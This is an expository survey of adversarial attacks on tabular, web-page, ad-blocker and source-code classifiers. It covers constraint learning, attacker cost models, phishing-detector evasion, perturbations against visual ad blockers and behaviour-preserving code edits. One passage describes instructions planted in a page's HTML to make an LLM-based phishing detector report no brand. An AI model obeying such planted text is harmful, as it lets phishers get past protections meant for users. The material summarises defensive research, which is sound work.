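Network traffic can have hundreds of rules to write down by hand. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned the rules from data instead. Their example concerns TCP and UDP, two protocols for sending data over a network. Only TCP messages carry certain flags, so a UDP record with a TCP flag is impossible.

The method starts with every rule that could hold and deletes each one that a real record breaks. For example, two yes-or-no columns, "uses TCP" and "has a TCP flag", have four possible combinations, so there are four candidate rules, each forbidding one combination. If the data contain TCP records with and without flags, and UDP records without them, the method deletes three of the rules. The remaining rule forbids a flag on a UDP record.

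A learned rule may also hold only because the data happen to lack a legitimate combination of values. Enforcing such a rule would restrict the attacker too much and make the model look safer than it is, so Sheatsley and colleagues aimed for the most permissive rules they could learn. To repair a candidate record that broke the rules, they used a solver that changes columns until the record satisfies the rules or the attacker's budget runs out.

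On network intrusion and phishing data, up to 82% of the adversarial examples produced by leading attacks broke the learned rules. Enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that domains with such rules are naturally harder to attack than images.

Later attacks search within the rules more efficiently. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write the rules as g(x) ≤ b, where g can be any differentiable function, and look for

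the smallest ‖δ‖2 such that g(x + δ) ≤ b and the model mislabels x + δ.

The algorithm gives each rule its own penalty and adjusts the penalties during the search. Its main version looks for a single δ to add to many records at once. A record counts as a success only if it is valid and the model mislabels it. Across data on loans, network traffic, medicine and industrial systems, the algorithm's success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's, and its search was at least 45 times faster.

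When a formula links columns, as it does for loan payments, the same δ may not work for every record. At 10% interest, raising the loan amount by $1,000 raises the monthly payment by $32.27 over 36 months but by $21.25 over 60, so no single change to the amount and payment columns keeps both loans consistent with the formula.

### What benchmarks count as a successful attack

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built *TabularBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 models. They found only five public datasets that came from real applications and had usable rules: Lending Club loans, botnet traffic (from computers that an attacker controls remotely), phishing addresses, Windows malware and hospital patients. Their attack runs CAPGD and then a slower genetic search, with an L2 limit of 0.5.

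Models with similar ordinary accuracy differed greatly under attack. On the loan data, attacks cut TabTransformer's accuracy from 69.5% to 7.9%, but STG's only from 66.4% to 53.6%. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack to 70.3%, but STG's training collapsed and left it at 12.1%. On Windows malware, every model scored at least 92% under attack without any defence. That result may be due more to the small L2 limit than to the models, since large insertions easily got past a Windows detector in Huang and colleagues' tests.

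Ignoring the rules can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on how testers count invalid records. If they count them as successful attacks, the model looks weaker, which is why Sheatsley and colleagues found that enforcing the rules made models look more robust. Simonetto and colleagues warn that ignoring the rules leads testers to overestimate robustness. Their benchmark, TabularBench, counts invalid records as failures, so an attack that ignores the rules mostly fails and the model looks strong, even if an attacker who followed the rules would succeed.

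FraudBench, a 2026 successor for financial data, measures this effect directly. Zeng and colleagues ran the same attack on the same neural network in three ways. In the first, they let the attack ignore the rules and discarded invalid records afterwards. In the second, they repaired each record after every step. In the third, they also blocked changes to columns the attacker couldn't control. The table gives the number of valid records that changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

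| Data | Discard afterwards | Repair at each step | Repair and block columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A tester who only discarded invalid loans would have found about four successful attacks and missed thousands. Blocking columns increased the number of successful attacks on loans, probably because it stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repair step didn't cover. For online payments, it removed most of the successful attacks because the model relied heavily on columns that the attacker couldn't change.

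Requiring attacks to follow the rules did not protect the loan model. Zeng and colleagues score models by how well they rank bad cases above good ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking of these loans would score about 0.20. The model scored 0.308 on unaltered loans, not much better than random, and 0.105 under attack, with or without the rules. Adversarial training brought the score under attack back to 0.316. Clipping extreme values before prediction, a common precaution, made no difference.

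AURORA, a testing tool released in November 2026, gives invalid or distant records less weight instead of excluding them. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measures numerical columns by straight-line distance and categorical columns by the number of entries that differ. A record counts fully up to a threshold distance, and its weight then falls to a tenth at twice that distance. The score is hard to interpret, because an attacker gains nothing from a record that the bank rejects, however close it is to the original. The tool's three tests for invalid records cover only categorical columns, so the 60-month loan with the wrong payment would pass.

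Attackers can target some newer models without changing the record being judged. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, reads a set of labelled example rows each time it makes a prediction, so it can handle a new task without retraining. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests attackers who tamper with those examples by flipping their labels or by choosing which correctly labelled rows to include.

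### Putting a price on each change

A feasible set describes which records can exist, but not which ones an attacker would bother to make. Kireev and colleagues replace the norm with a cost c(x, x′), the amount an attacker must spend to turn record x into x′. They describe two attackers:

- The *cost-bounded* attacker has a fixed budget ε and accepts any successful change with c(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- The *utility-bounded* attacker compares the cost with the gain g, such as the size of the loan, and goes ahead if g − c(x, x′) is at least τ, the smallest acceptable profit.

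For home loans, they estimated what each change would cost, partly from prices on criminal markets. Applying at a different hour costs $0.10, and a new phone number costs $10. Temporarily putting a car in the applicant's name costs $100, and a forged diploma costs $1,000. Raising a credit score costs $10,000 each time the attacker halves its distance from a perfect score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95, even though the first change is larger under every Lp norm.

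Suppose the lender's model refuses the 36-month loan but would approve a 60-month loan to someone with a new phone number and a car. If changing the term on the form costs $0.10, like the other trivial edits, the three changes cost $110.10 in total. A cost-bounded attacker with $100 can't afford them. A utility-bounded attacker who plans to take the $10,000 and never repay it makes $9,889.90, but would lose $10.10 by making the same changes for a $100 loan. An applicant who means to repay would also owe about $1,132 more in interest because of the longer term.

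The payment column has no price because the lender fills it in. But unless the payment formula is enforced as a rule, a price of zero would let the attacker set the payment to any value. Kireev and colleagues allow such rules in their definitions but avoid interdependent columns in their experiments.

In tests on the IEEE-CIS payment records, the attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. Averaged over three models, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10 and 57% with $30. Since a $10 budget doesn't cover changing the card type, the attacks made with it cost at most $0.30 each.

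In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues use the same dataset but let each column change by at most 0.1. Switching a category column means moving it from 0 to 1, so this norm limit rules out every change of category, including the kind that Kireev and colleagues price at a few cents. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is a stress test and not a model of an attacker's costs.

The simplest defence is to ignore every column that the attacker can change. On a dataset of Twitter bots, this lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3%, so there was little reason to try a more elaborate defence. Accuracy fell much more on the payments data (from 75.5% to 68.5%) and the home loan data (from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gets 50%).

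For those two datasets, Kireev and colleagues used adversarial training. Training against a fixed budget worked against attackers who had no more than that budget, but on home loans it did little against profit-seeking attackers, and some versions increased their profits. Training with a budget that grew with the size of the loan helped against both kinds of attacker. The defender has to guess what changes cost the attacker, but a low guess is safe because a model that withstands attackers with cheap changes also withstands those who have to pay more. However, defending against very cheap changes can reduce accuracy. On the payments, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the changeable columns was the better choice.

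### Reshaping the norm

If each column has a fixed price per unit of change, and raising a value costs as much as lowering it, the total cost is a weighted L1 norm, the sum of each change's size times its price. Kireev and colleagues train against a set of roughly this shape, with separate prices for increases and decreases, because projecting onto it is fast. A defender can therefore keep much of the norm-based method and change only the shape of the limit.

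Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace ‖δ‖p ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖p ≤ ε,

where Ω is now a matrix instead of a list of rules. A diagonal matrix gives each column its own limit, and the defender can also block changes to some columns entirely. A full matrix can reflect how columns vary together. With Σ as the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of columns moves together in the data, one choice gives the *Mahalanobis distance*, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

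Suppose the loan amount and the monthly payment, rescaled to have the same spread, have a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by 1, the change measures 1.41 in L2 distance and 1.03 in Mahalanobis distance. If the amount rises by 1 and the payment falls by 1, the L2 distance is still 1.41, but the Mahalanobis distance is 4.47. Mahalanobis distance therefore penalizes moving the two columns in opposite directions without needing a hand-written rule.

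Reshaping the training limit on perturbations to fit the data can produce a better defence with little extra loss of accuracy. Erdemir and colleagues trained PDF detectors in feature space and tested them on files edited by EvadeML. The detector resisted 11.1% of attacks after ordinary training, 87.4% after training with a plain L2 limit and 92.9% after training with a Mahalanobis limit based on harmless files. The two limits gave about the same accuracy on unaltered files. Reshaped limits also beat the plain one on Windows malware, credit applications and Twitter spam.

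Robustness certificates can also use a Mahalanobis limit on changes. For one spam detector, Erdemir and colleagues could certify 80.2% of spammers within this limit, compared with 34.7% within a plain limit. The two limits allow different sets of changes, so the higher figure doesn't show that the detector is safer against a given attacker.

The Mahalanobis limit relies on correlations, which are weaker than rules. It restricts mismatched loan payments but still allows small mismatches, which the lender's software would reject. It also measures a change and its reverse as the same size, although lowering one's stated income is presumably easier than raising it with documents to match. Erdemir and colleagues treat whole-number columns as continuous and drop categories with no natural order, leaving 12 of the 20 columns in their credit data. Their argument that a small Mahalanobis distance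 keeps records realistic assumes that the data follow a normal distribution. The limit also doesn't account for what the attacker stands to gain.

### Does training on unrealistic records help?

Realistic attacks are slow, so using them in training takes a lot of computation. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that on botnet traffic, projected gradient descent (PGD) took 0.12 seconds per example, while FENCE, an attack that follows the rules of network traffic, took 0.95 seconds. On Windows malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds, while AIMED, which edits working programs, took 45.3 seconds.

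They tested whether training on the cheap examples protects a model against realistic attacks, using three applications with seven datasets and giving each method the same number of training examples. The answer differed by application:

| Application | Realistic attack | Did unrealistic examples protect the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | FENCE changes traffic features within the rules | Yes, effectively |
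| Text classification | TextFooler replaces words with synonyms | Only a little |
| Windows malware | AIMED edits the program file | No |

Producing more unrealistic examples didn't protect the text and malware models. To find out why, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and distance that each attack moved an example. They measured distance relative to the gap between the original and the nearest real example in the attacker's target class. For botnet traffic, and partly for text, the unrealistic attack moved examples in similar directions and about as far as the realistic one. For malware, it moved them in different directions and a much shorter distance.

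The same explanation fits the PDF results, where Tong and colleagues' simulated attacker switched off script features that a real attacker has to keep. However, the explanation is after the fact and based on three applications. Training on altered feature vectors also did poorly in tests with Eykholt and colleagues' toolkit, raising a model's accuracy against valid attacks from 19% to only 29% and lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs from 92% to 82%.

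A defender can compare directions before running a full round of training, but the comparison requires at least a small batch of realistic examples. At AIMED's speed, generating a thousand would take about twelve and a half hours.

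## Web pages: phishing detectors and ad blockers

A phishing page imitates a bank, a shop or another trusted site to collect passwords and card numbers. Its author can change more than a dishonest loan applicant can, because browsers accept almost any source file. After an edit, the page must still look convincing and its form must still send the victim's data to the attacker.

### From source code to picture

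A browser combines a page's tree of elements with style rules and paints the result. Scripts can change the tree while the page loads and afterwards. *PERCIVAL* (Din, Tigas and colleagues, 2019) describes the last steps of this process in Blink, the engine that draws pages in Chrome and Brave. Blink converts the layout into a list of drawing commands, decodes any image files and carries out the commands to produce the pixels.

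Information disappears along the way. Comments never reach the screen, for example, and the pixels of a sentence don't record whether one element held it or five. Many different sources therefore give the same picture. Here is a short page:

```html
<!DOCTYPE html>
<title>Mill Lane Bakery</title>
<p>Open from eight until two.</p>
```

And here is a longer one:

```html
<!DOCTYPE html>
<title>Mill Lane Bakery</title>
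<!-- Hours checked in March -->
<section>
  <div>
    <p><span>Open from eight</span>
       <span>until two.</span></p>
  </div>
</section>
```

With its default styles, a browser displays both files as the same line of text in the same place. The second file has over 100 extra characters and a different tree of elements, so its edit distance from the first is over 100. Deleting the slash from `</title>` in the first file is an edit distance of only 1, but the browser then treats everything that follows as part of the title and shows a blank page.

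### Detectors that read the source

Many phishing detectors classify a page without rendering it. The feature map used in *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2022) computes 35 features from the web address and 22 from the HTML, including the length of the address, whether the page has hidden input fields, and the share of links and images that point to other sites. That share is often high on phishing pages, partly because they link to the site of the company they imitate.

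An attacker can easily change such features. If a page has four links to its own site and six to others, 60% of its links are external. Adding 50 invisible links to its own site lowers that share to 10% without changing what the visitor sees.

*Multi-SpacePhish* extends SpacePhish, a conference paper by the same three researchers. They distinguish three stages at which an attacker could interfere with a detector:

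| Stage | Access the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The website | Control of the phishing page | Use a shorter web address |
| Preprocessing | Power to alter the feature extractor's output, which must still pass consistency checks | Record a 40-character address as having 20 characters |
| The model's input | Power to alter the features after those checks | Record an address as having no characters |

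Every phisher has the first kind of access. The others require breaking into the detector, for example on a device the attacker has already compromised. Yuan and colleagues use this scheme to defend older experiments that altered feature vectors directly. Pierazzi and colleagues had criticised those experiments because the vectors might not match any real object. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attacker who can write to the vector doesn't need a matching page. This is true, but an attacker with that much access could presumably change the detector's verdict as well. Yuan and colleagues also consider such attackers very unlikely in phishing.

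### Cheap changes, made blind

For their main tests, Yuan and colleagues assumed a phisher who knows roughly which features detectors use but can't query the detector or see its output. This attacker can shorten the web address with a public service, change the links in the HTML, or do both. The HTML change added 50 invisible links to pages in the δPhish dataset, while in the Zenodo dataset it rewrote the links in a form that the feature extractor didn't count.

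The researchers trained 18 detectors, one for each combination of three learning algorithms, three feature sets and two datasets, and repeated the training 50 times. They then tested the attacks on 100 phishing pages per dataset. On δPhish, the two changes together cut the detection rate of a logistic regression model with all 57 features from 86% to 36%. The rates for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On Zenodo, the logistic regression model failed again, but the neural network's detection rate fell only slightly and the random forest's showed no statistically significant drop.

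Some changes made phishing pages easier to detect. A random forest that used only web addresses caught 56% of the δPhish pages before the attacker shortened the addresses and about 84% afterwards, probably because the extractor treats a shortening service as a warning sign.

In a second round, the team tried 24 more HTML changes and sorted them by how easily a visitor would notice them. The most effective invisible change was adding a large amount of hidden content, which on δPhish cut the detection rate of the random forest with all features from 94.5% to 3.7%. The most effective obvious change, a new font colour, barely affected most of the detectors. How noticeable a change was had little to do with its effect on detection, as one would expect of a detector that never renders the page.

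These figures somewhat overstate the threat, because they describe the best change in each group, which the researchers found by testing them all. A phisher who couldn't test the changes would have to guess. The hidden content had mixed effects on eight detectors from a competition run by security companies. Each detector gave ten phishing pages a score between 0 and 1. The hidden content lowered the average score from about 0.9 to 0.02 on two of the detectors and to about 0.5 on two more, but slightly raised it on the other four.

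### Raze to the Ground

An attacker who can see the detector's score doesn't have to guess. Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, studied the 22 HTML features one by one and designed 14 new changes to counter them, in addition to two from SpacePhish. They designed each change to keep the page's appearance and behaviour. The changes work in three main ways:

- They add elements that the visitor can't see, which shifts counts and ratios.
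- They replace a construction that the extractor looks for with an equivalent one that it doesn't.
- They put a harmless value in the source and have a script restore the original when the page loads.

Eleven of the changes have their full effect the first time, so the attacker tries each once and keeps it if the score falls. The other five add elements and may need repeating, so the attacker tries all five in each of five rounds and keeps the best one if it lowers the score. The search takes at most 11 + 5 × 5 = 36 queries, though Montaruli and colleagues report that 30 were enough.

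The table gives the share of 100 phishing pages from δPhish that each detector caught, with false alarms held at 1%.

| Detector | Features | No attack | 50 hidden links | Search with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | HTML | 81% | 33% | 0% |
| Neural network | HTML and address | 94% | 93% | 0% |
| Random forest | HTML | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Random forest | HTML and address | 97% | 96% | 0% |
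| Logistic regression | HTML | 72% | 51% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | HTML and address | 86% | 77% | 0% |

After the first 11 queries, detection was below 50% for every model except the random forest with both kinds of feature, which still caught 53%. Adding features from the web address didn't protect any model, even though the attack didn't change the address.

Montaruli and colleagues didn't test commercial detectors, and they designed their changes around the published features that the target models used. A detector with different features might hold up better for a while, although phishers can read the published research too.

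The third kind of change works because the extractor reads the file without running its scripts. Yuan and colleagues chose this for speed, since users don't want to wait seconds for a safety check before each page opens. An extractor that rendered the page first and counted only visible elements would presumably stop much of the attack, but every check would take longer. Defenders could also drop the features that attackers can easily change, but sometimes the detector then catches far fewer phishing pages. On δPhish, a random forest caught 97% of ordinary phishing pages with all the features and 94% with HTML alone, but only 45% with the address alone.

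### Logos, screenshots and language models

Other detectors start from what the visitor sees. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* describes detectors that compare a page with outside references, such as a collection of brand logos and each brand's domains. If a page shows a bank's logo but its address isn't the bank's, it is probably phishing. Invisible links don't affect a logo match. These detectors need more computation, and someone has to keep the references up to date.

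*A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) tries to detect phishing from the layout and colours of the whole screenshot, without a collection of logos. It reaches 92% accuracy, while Phishpedia, a well-known logo matcher, has a reported accuracy of 99.2% on its developers' own data. Neither test included pages altered to fool the detector.

A phisher may not need to alter a logo if the page works without one. *PhishGen* (2026) tests how well language models write phishing pages. GPT-4.1, a commercial model, produced working pages 86.3% to 94.1% of the time. The generated pages reproduced the brand's name and text more often than its logo, and their average visual similarity to the real site was only 2.02 out of 5. Phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use, did better on logos but still scored only 42.2%. A logo matcher has little to match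 on many of these pages. The pages may also fool fewer people, although a victim in a hurry doesn't compare the page with the original.

Language models can also detect phishing. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) compares models of up to 70 billion parameters that read the HTML as text, so what they read can differ from what the user sees on screen. *KnowPhish* (2024) tests three attacks that exploit this difference. One adds text to the HTML that instructs the model to report no brand. Another replaces the page's text with pictures of text, which leaves the model nothing to read. The defenders countered the pictures by switching to a model that reads screenshots. *PhishAgent* (2024) tests instructions placed in the HTML, the screenshot or both, on 500 phishing pages.

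Both systems reportedly held up reasonably well in their developers' own tests, but the developers also chose the attacks. The defenses that Nasr and colleagues later broke had been tested the same way.

### What real phishers do

There is little direct evidence. Yuan and colleagues argue that phishers won't put much effort into evading a model. Most attempts fail even when the page gets through, because the victim still has to type in a password, and a page is worthless once it appears on a blocklist. They cite two findings that fit this view. Ke Tian and colleagues found that phishers who move their pages from site to site can stay off more than 90% of popular blocklists for over a month without any adversarial search. Bin Liang and colleagues broke Google Chrome's built-in phishing filter, but needed more than 24 hours of queries.

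The attack in *Raze to the Ground* used 36 queries, which weakens the argument from cost, at least where a phisher can get scores from a detector. The argument also concerns the average phisher, whereas someone who sells phishing kits could work out a set of changes once and reuse it for every customer. *PhishLang* (2024) makes the related point that attackers prefer changes that work on many detectors to changes that beat one.

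It is also unclear how careful a phisher has to be about appearance. *PhishLang* notes that adversarial pages in earlier studies often had odd layouts, which make users suspicious. Yuan and colleagues, however, argue that phishing works because people are distracted, so a visible change may not make the attack less effective. Studying pages that criminals have put online could help settle this. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examines how attackers manipulate logos, using 451,000 phishing websites, and then tests detectors on systematically altered logos.

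### Ad blockers move from markup to pixels

In ad blocking, the user is the defender and the website is the attacker. Most blockers use lists of rules about web addresses and markup, and publishers respond by changing their markup. Facebook, for example, keeps rewriting the code behind the word "Sponsored" so that blockers can't find it, but users still see the same word.

*Perceptual* ad blockers look for what people see instead. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, sort them into three designs:

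- *Element-based* blockers take images or text from the page's tree of elements and look for labels such as the AdChoices logo, which many advertising networks put on their ads.
- *Frame-based* blockers classify separate pieces of displayed content, such as the contents of one advertising frame.
- *Page-based* blockers take a screenshot of the whole page and mark where the ads are.

The first design still depends on markup. A site can store several logos in one image file and use style rules to show only one, or build a logo from two pieces. Both are ordinary web practice, and both can confuse a blocker that assumes each image file appears on screen unchanged. The other two designs avoid this because they work on content the browser has already drawn. But their input is an image whose pixels the publisher or advertising network can alter.

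### Why ad blockers are in a bad position

Tramèr and colleagues consider four possible attackers: publishers, who run the sites; advertising networks, which fill the sites' ad space; advertisers; and ordinary users who post content. Because the blocker has to run in the user's browser, any of them can download it, extract the model and take their time preparing an attack offline with full knowledge of the parameters. The blocker then has to respond in a fraction of a second on a home computer.

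False alarms are useful to these attackers too. A publisher can plant a harmless element that the blocker mistakes for an ad, and a script on the page can check whether the element has disappeared. If it has, the publisher knows the visitor uses an ad blocker and can refuse to show the article. About 30% of the 10,000 most visited sites used such bait. Facebook has also hidden fake ad labels in ordinary posts so that blockers remove the posts and annoy their own users.

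Detecting tampering isn't enough to defend an ad blocker, because the attacker may want the element either shown or blocked. It might be enough for a malware scanner, which can treat any sign of tampering as grounds for suspicion.

### Results on seven classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual classifiers. They took some from existing ad blockers and research, and built the others to resemble these. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

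| Classifier | What it looks for | Missed without attack | Change allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | Up to 3 empty rows or columns | 100% |
| SIFT (matches corners and edges) | AdChoices logo with text | 0 of 17 | L2 of 1.5 | 100% |
| Text recognition | The word "AdChoices" | 1 of 17 | L2 of 2.0 | 100% |
| Object detector | AdChoices logo in a frame | 5 of 29 | L-infinity of 4/255 | 100% |
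| ResNet | Ad in a frame | 21 of 39 | L-infinity of 2/255 | 100% |
| Percival | Large ad in a frame | 3 of 33 | L-infinity of 2/255 | 100% |
| Page-based detector | Ads in a screenshot | 6 of 30 | Depends on the attacker | 95–100% |

Average hashing shrinks an image and records which pixels are brighter than the mean, so small pixel changes hardly change the hash. But adding a few transparent rows of pixels at the edge of the logo defeats it, and these rows are invisible on the page.

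The page-based detector was the hardest target because nobody controls the whole screenshot. A publisher can't edit the ads, and an advertising network can't edit the page around them. Neither knows exactly what the other will supply, and neither can compute a new perturbation for every combination. They need one perturbation δ that works on all of them. The detector proposes 10,647 boxes per screenshot and keeps those with a confidence above τ = 0.5, so the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

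the sum over training pages x and boxes b of max(conf_b(x ⊙ δ) − (τ − κ), 0).

Here x ⊙ δ is the page with δ applied in the area the attacker controls, conf_b is the detector's confidence in box b, and κ is a safety margin. A box adds nothing to the sum once its confidence is far enough below the threshold. If the sum reaches zero, the detector finds no ads on any of the training pages.

For the publisher's attack, Tramèr and colleagues trained δ on 200 screenshots of news sites. The result was a 20-kilobyte image that they repeated across the whole page as a nearly transparent layer. It hid every ad on 20 screenshots from other sites. A different pattern in a small page footer caused false alarms on 19 of the 20. An advertising network, which controls only the ads, couldn't easily find one pattern for all websites but did find one for its ads on the BBC's site. (The results table puts that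 attack's success at 95%, the text at 100%.)

Percival, the blocker that Din and colleagues built into Chromium and Brave, isn't vulnerable to the transparent layer because it takes each image straight from the browser's decoder, before the browser combines it with anything else on the page. It is also practical, since the model takes up less than 2 megabytes, agrees with a standard rule list 96.76% of the time and adds an average of 178 milliseconds to page rendering. But an advertising network can still alter the ad image. Using the project's own modified browser, Tramèr and colleagues got an altered ad past Percival and made it classify an altered white box as an ad.

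### Blocking someone else's post

Page-based detection also creates a problem that the older blockers didn't have. In Tramèr and colleagues' example, a Facebook user called Jerry uploads a slightly altered picture, which appears near a post by Tom. The blocker classifies Tom's post as an ad and removes it for everyone who uses the blocker.

This attack works because the detector uses the entire screenshot to place each box, which makes it faster and more accurate. Jerry can therefore adjust his own pixels until the detector is confident about a box around Tom's post. Facebook doesn't let Jerry edit Tom's posts, and browsers keep content from different sites apart. But the blocker can change anything on the page, and its model doesn't track who owns which part. An image classifier that judges each picture separately, as Percival does, shouldn't have this weakness.

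### When a pixel norm is the right limit

Gilmer and colleagues had looked for a compelling example of a real attacker who must make changes too small to see, and found none. Tramèr and colleagues answer that ad blocking is a perfect example. An advertising network has to show the ad its client paid for, can't keep trying new ads until one gets through, and doesn't want to spoil the page for users. It also knows the model and supplies exact pixel values, with no camera in between.

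An Lp budget is easier to justify here than for other attacks on web pages, but it is still stricter than the attacker's real limit. The altered ad has to satisfy the client and keep a recognisable ad label, as regulations require, but it can look different from the original, which users never see. Tramèr and colleagues describe a small norm as sufficient for a change to go unnoticed, and their own attack on average hashing falls outside any small norm. Their success at 2/255 proves that the classifiers are unsafe, but a classifier that resisted every change of that size could still fail against a slightly larger logo or a new background.

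Page layout adds conditions that a norm doesn't express. A fuller threat model for a screenshot would specify the region the attacker controls, how much each pixel there may change, and the range of pages on which the same change has to work. With the publisher's transparent layer at 99% transparency, a pixel with value v under a layer with value m becomes 0.99v + 0.01m, so it changes by 0.01 × (m − v), or at most about 2.6/255. This amounts to a small L-infinity budget over the whole screen, while an advertising network can change only the ads.

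A pixel norm is no use for measuring attacks on detectors that read source code. The changes in *Raze to the Ground* aim to leave the displayed page as it was, so their intended size is zero in every pixel norm. Six detectors that had caught most phishing pages caught none after these changes.

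## Source code: edits that leave behaviour unchanged

Many different source files can do the same thing, just as many HTML files can produce the same picture. This function, in the programming language C, counts how many marks in a list are below a limit:

```c
int count_below(int *marks, int n, int limit) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (marks[i] < limit)
            total++;
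    }
    return total;
}
```

The list holds n marks, numbered from 0 to n − 1 in C. Adding one character to change `i < n` to `i <= n` makes the loop run once too often and read whatever is in memory after the end of the list. Errors of this kind can be security flaws. Renaming all five variables to v1, v2 and so on makes the function look quite different but doesn't change what it does.

The table gives measurements for these two edits and two others. A compiler first splits code into tokens, which are names, numbers and symbols, and this function has 51 of them. The syntax tree records how the tokens fit together, for example which statements belong to the loop.

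| Edit | Characters | Tokens | Syntax tree | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i < n` becomes `i <= n` | 1 | 1 | 1 label changes | Different |
| All five variables get new names | 47 | 13 | 13 labels change | Same |
| A while loop replaces the for loop | About 35 | 10 | Loop changes type, two branches move | Same |
| Someone adds a short comment | 26 | 0 | No change | Same |

By all three counts, the memory error is a smaller change than the renaming or the new loop. A budget of five tokens would allow the error but forbid the renaming. Comparing only the shape of the tree would not distinguish the error from the renaming, because neither changes it.

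Another option is to measure the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent pieces of code. But an embedding can change a lot when behaviour stays the same. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) renamed the variables in a function that writes data to a file. This raised the similarity between the function's embedding and that of the search query "fastest way to load data" from 0.26 to 0.68, although the function still only wrote files. A cap on embedding distance would exclude exactly the renamings that fool the model.

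Distances between texts also come in steps. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, study how rewording a programming task affects the code a model writes. They point out that the largest safe distance can be smaller than the shortest distance to a failure, with no possible input between the two, and that both distances depend on the chosen metric.

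Researchers who attack code models therefore mostly define the allowed edits by what the edits preserve. The size of an edit still matters if a person reviews it, and reviewers usually see a list of changed lines. The memory error changes one of the function's eight lines, and the renaming changes six.

### Edits that are supposed to change nothing

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 supposedly behaviour-preserving edits from 28 publications. They fall roughly into four groups:

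- *Renaming* gives variables, parameters or functions new names. Of the 28 publications, 25 rename variables.
- *Unused code* includes variables that nothing reads and branches that never run.
- *Equivalent restructuring* expresses the same steps differently, for example by swapping the two halves of an if statement and reversing its condition, or by moving a block into a function of its own.
- *Comments and layout* are for human readers, and a C compiler ignores them almost entirely. (Special characters can also make an editor display code in a different order from the one the compiler reads, but that is a problem with text in general.)

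Even simple edits can change a program's behaviour by mistake. Renaming a variable has to change every use of it and avoid names that are already taken. Replacing a for loop with a while loop is safe in the function above, but not if the loop contains `continue`, which skips to the next round. A for loop still adds 1 to i after a `continue`, but the rewritten loop would skip that step and might never finish.

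Hort and colleagues found that such mistakes are common in published tools. They took 39 edits from the code released with four publications and checked up to 20 altered functions per edit. For 23 edits, at least one function behaved differently afterwards. As with the Android attacks that Scano and colleagues repeated, some reported successes may therefore involve programs whose behaviour changed.

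### Checking that behaviour is the same

Researchers offer several kinds of evidence that an edit preserves behaviour:

1. The altered code parses, so it follows the grammar of the language. The memory error passes this check.
2. It compiles, which also rules out undeclared variables and many mismatched types. The memory error passes again.
3. It gives the right outputs in tests. With the marks 40 and 70 and a limit of 50, the faulty function also reads whatever follows the 70 in memory. If that happens to be 50 or more, the function returns 1, the correct answer.
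4. It is equivalent by construction, because the attacker used only edits that are safe for every program. This argument covers inputs that nobody tested, but it fails if the editing tool has a bug.
5. Someone has proved that this particular pair of programs is equivalent.

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers on the security of AI for code, describes similar checks for programs that a model has translated into another language. Some researchers run both versions on many inputs and compare the results, and others produce proofs that a computer can check.

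No procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent for every pair of programs. Suppose we add an instruction to the function above, just before `return total;`, that runs a program P and ignores its result. P can be any program that displays nothing and changes nothing outside itself. The new function returns the same total as the old one if P finishes, and never returns if P runs forever. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any such P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in general. Particular pairs can still be easy to decide, such as when the only edit is a careful renaming.

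### Authorship, and names that look natural

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, attacked models that predict who wrote a program from its style. A programmer might evade such a model to publish anonymously, and a malware author might use the attack to have their code attributed to someone else. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same, so they designed each edit to preserve behaviour as far as possible. They admit that one edit, which replaces a variable-length string with a fixed-length array, isn't strictly equivalent. They also required the edited code to look plausible, so they ruled out junk code and unusual syntax.

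The dataset contains 1,632 C++ files by 204 people who had solved the same eight problems in a programming contest. The attacker can submit code to the model and see its scores, but knows nothing else about it. A single edit often leaves the scores unchanged, so the attack can't just keep whichever edit helps most. Instead, it tries sequences of up to five edits, checks how they change the scores and continues from the most promising ones.

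The attack reduced the accuracy of two attribution models from 90% and 88% to about 1%. In most cases it changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. But for one model, most successful attacks changed about half of the features, because the feature map turns each small edit into changes in many features. Under a limit on changed features, these small edits would have counted as very large.

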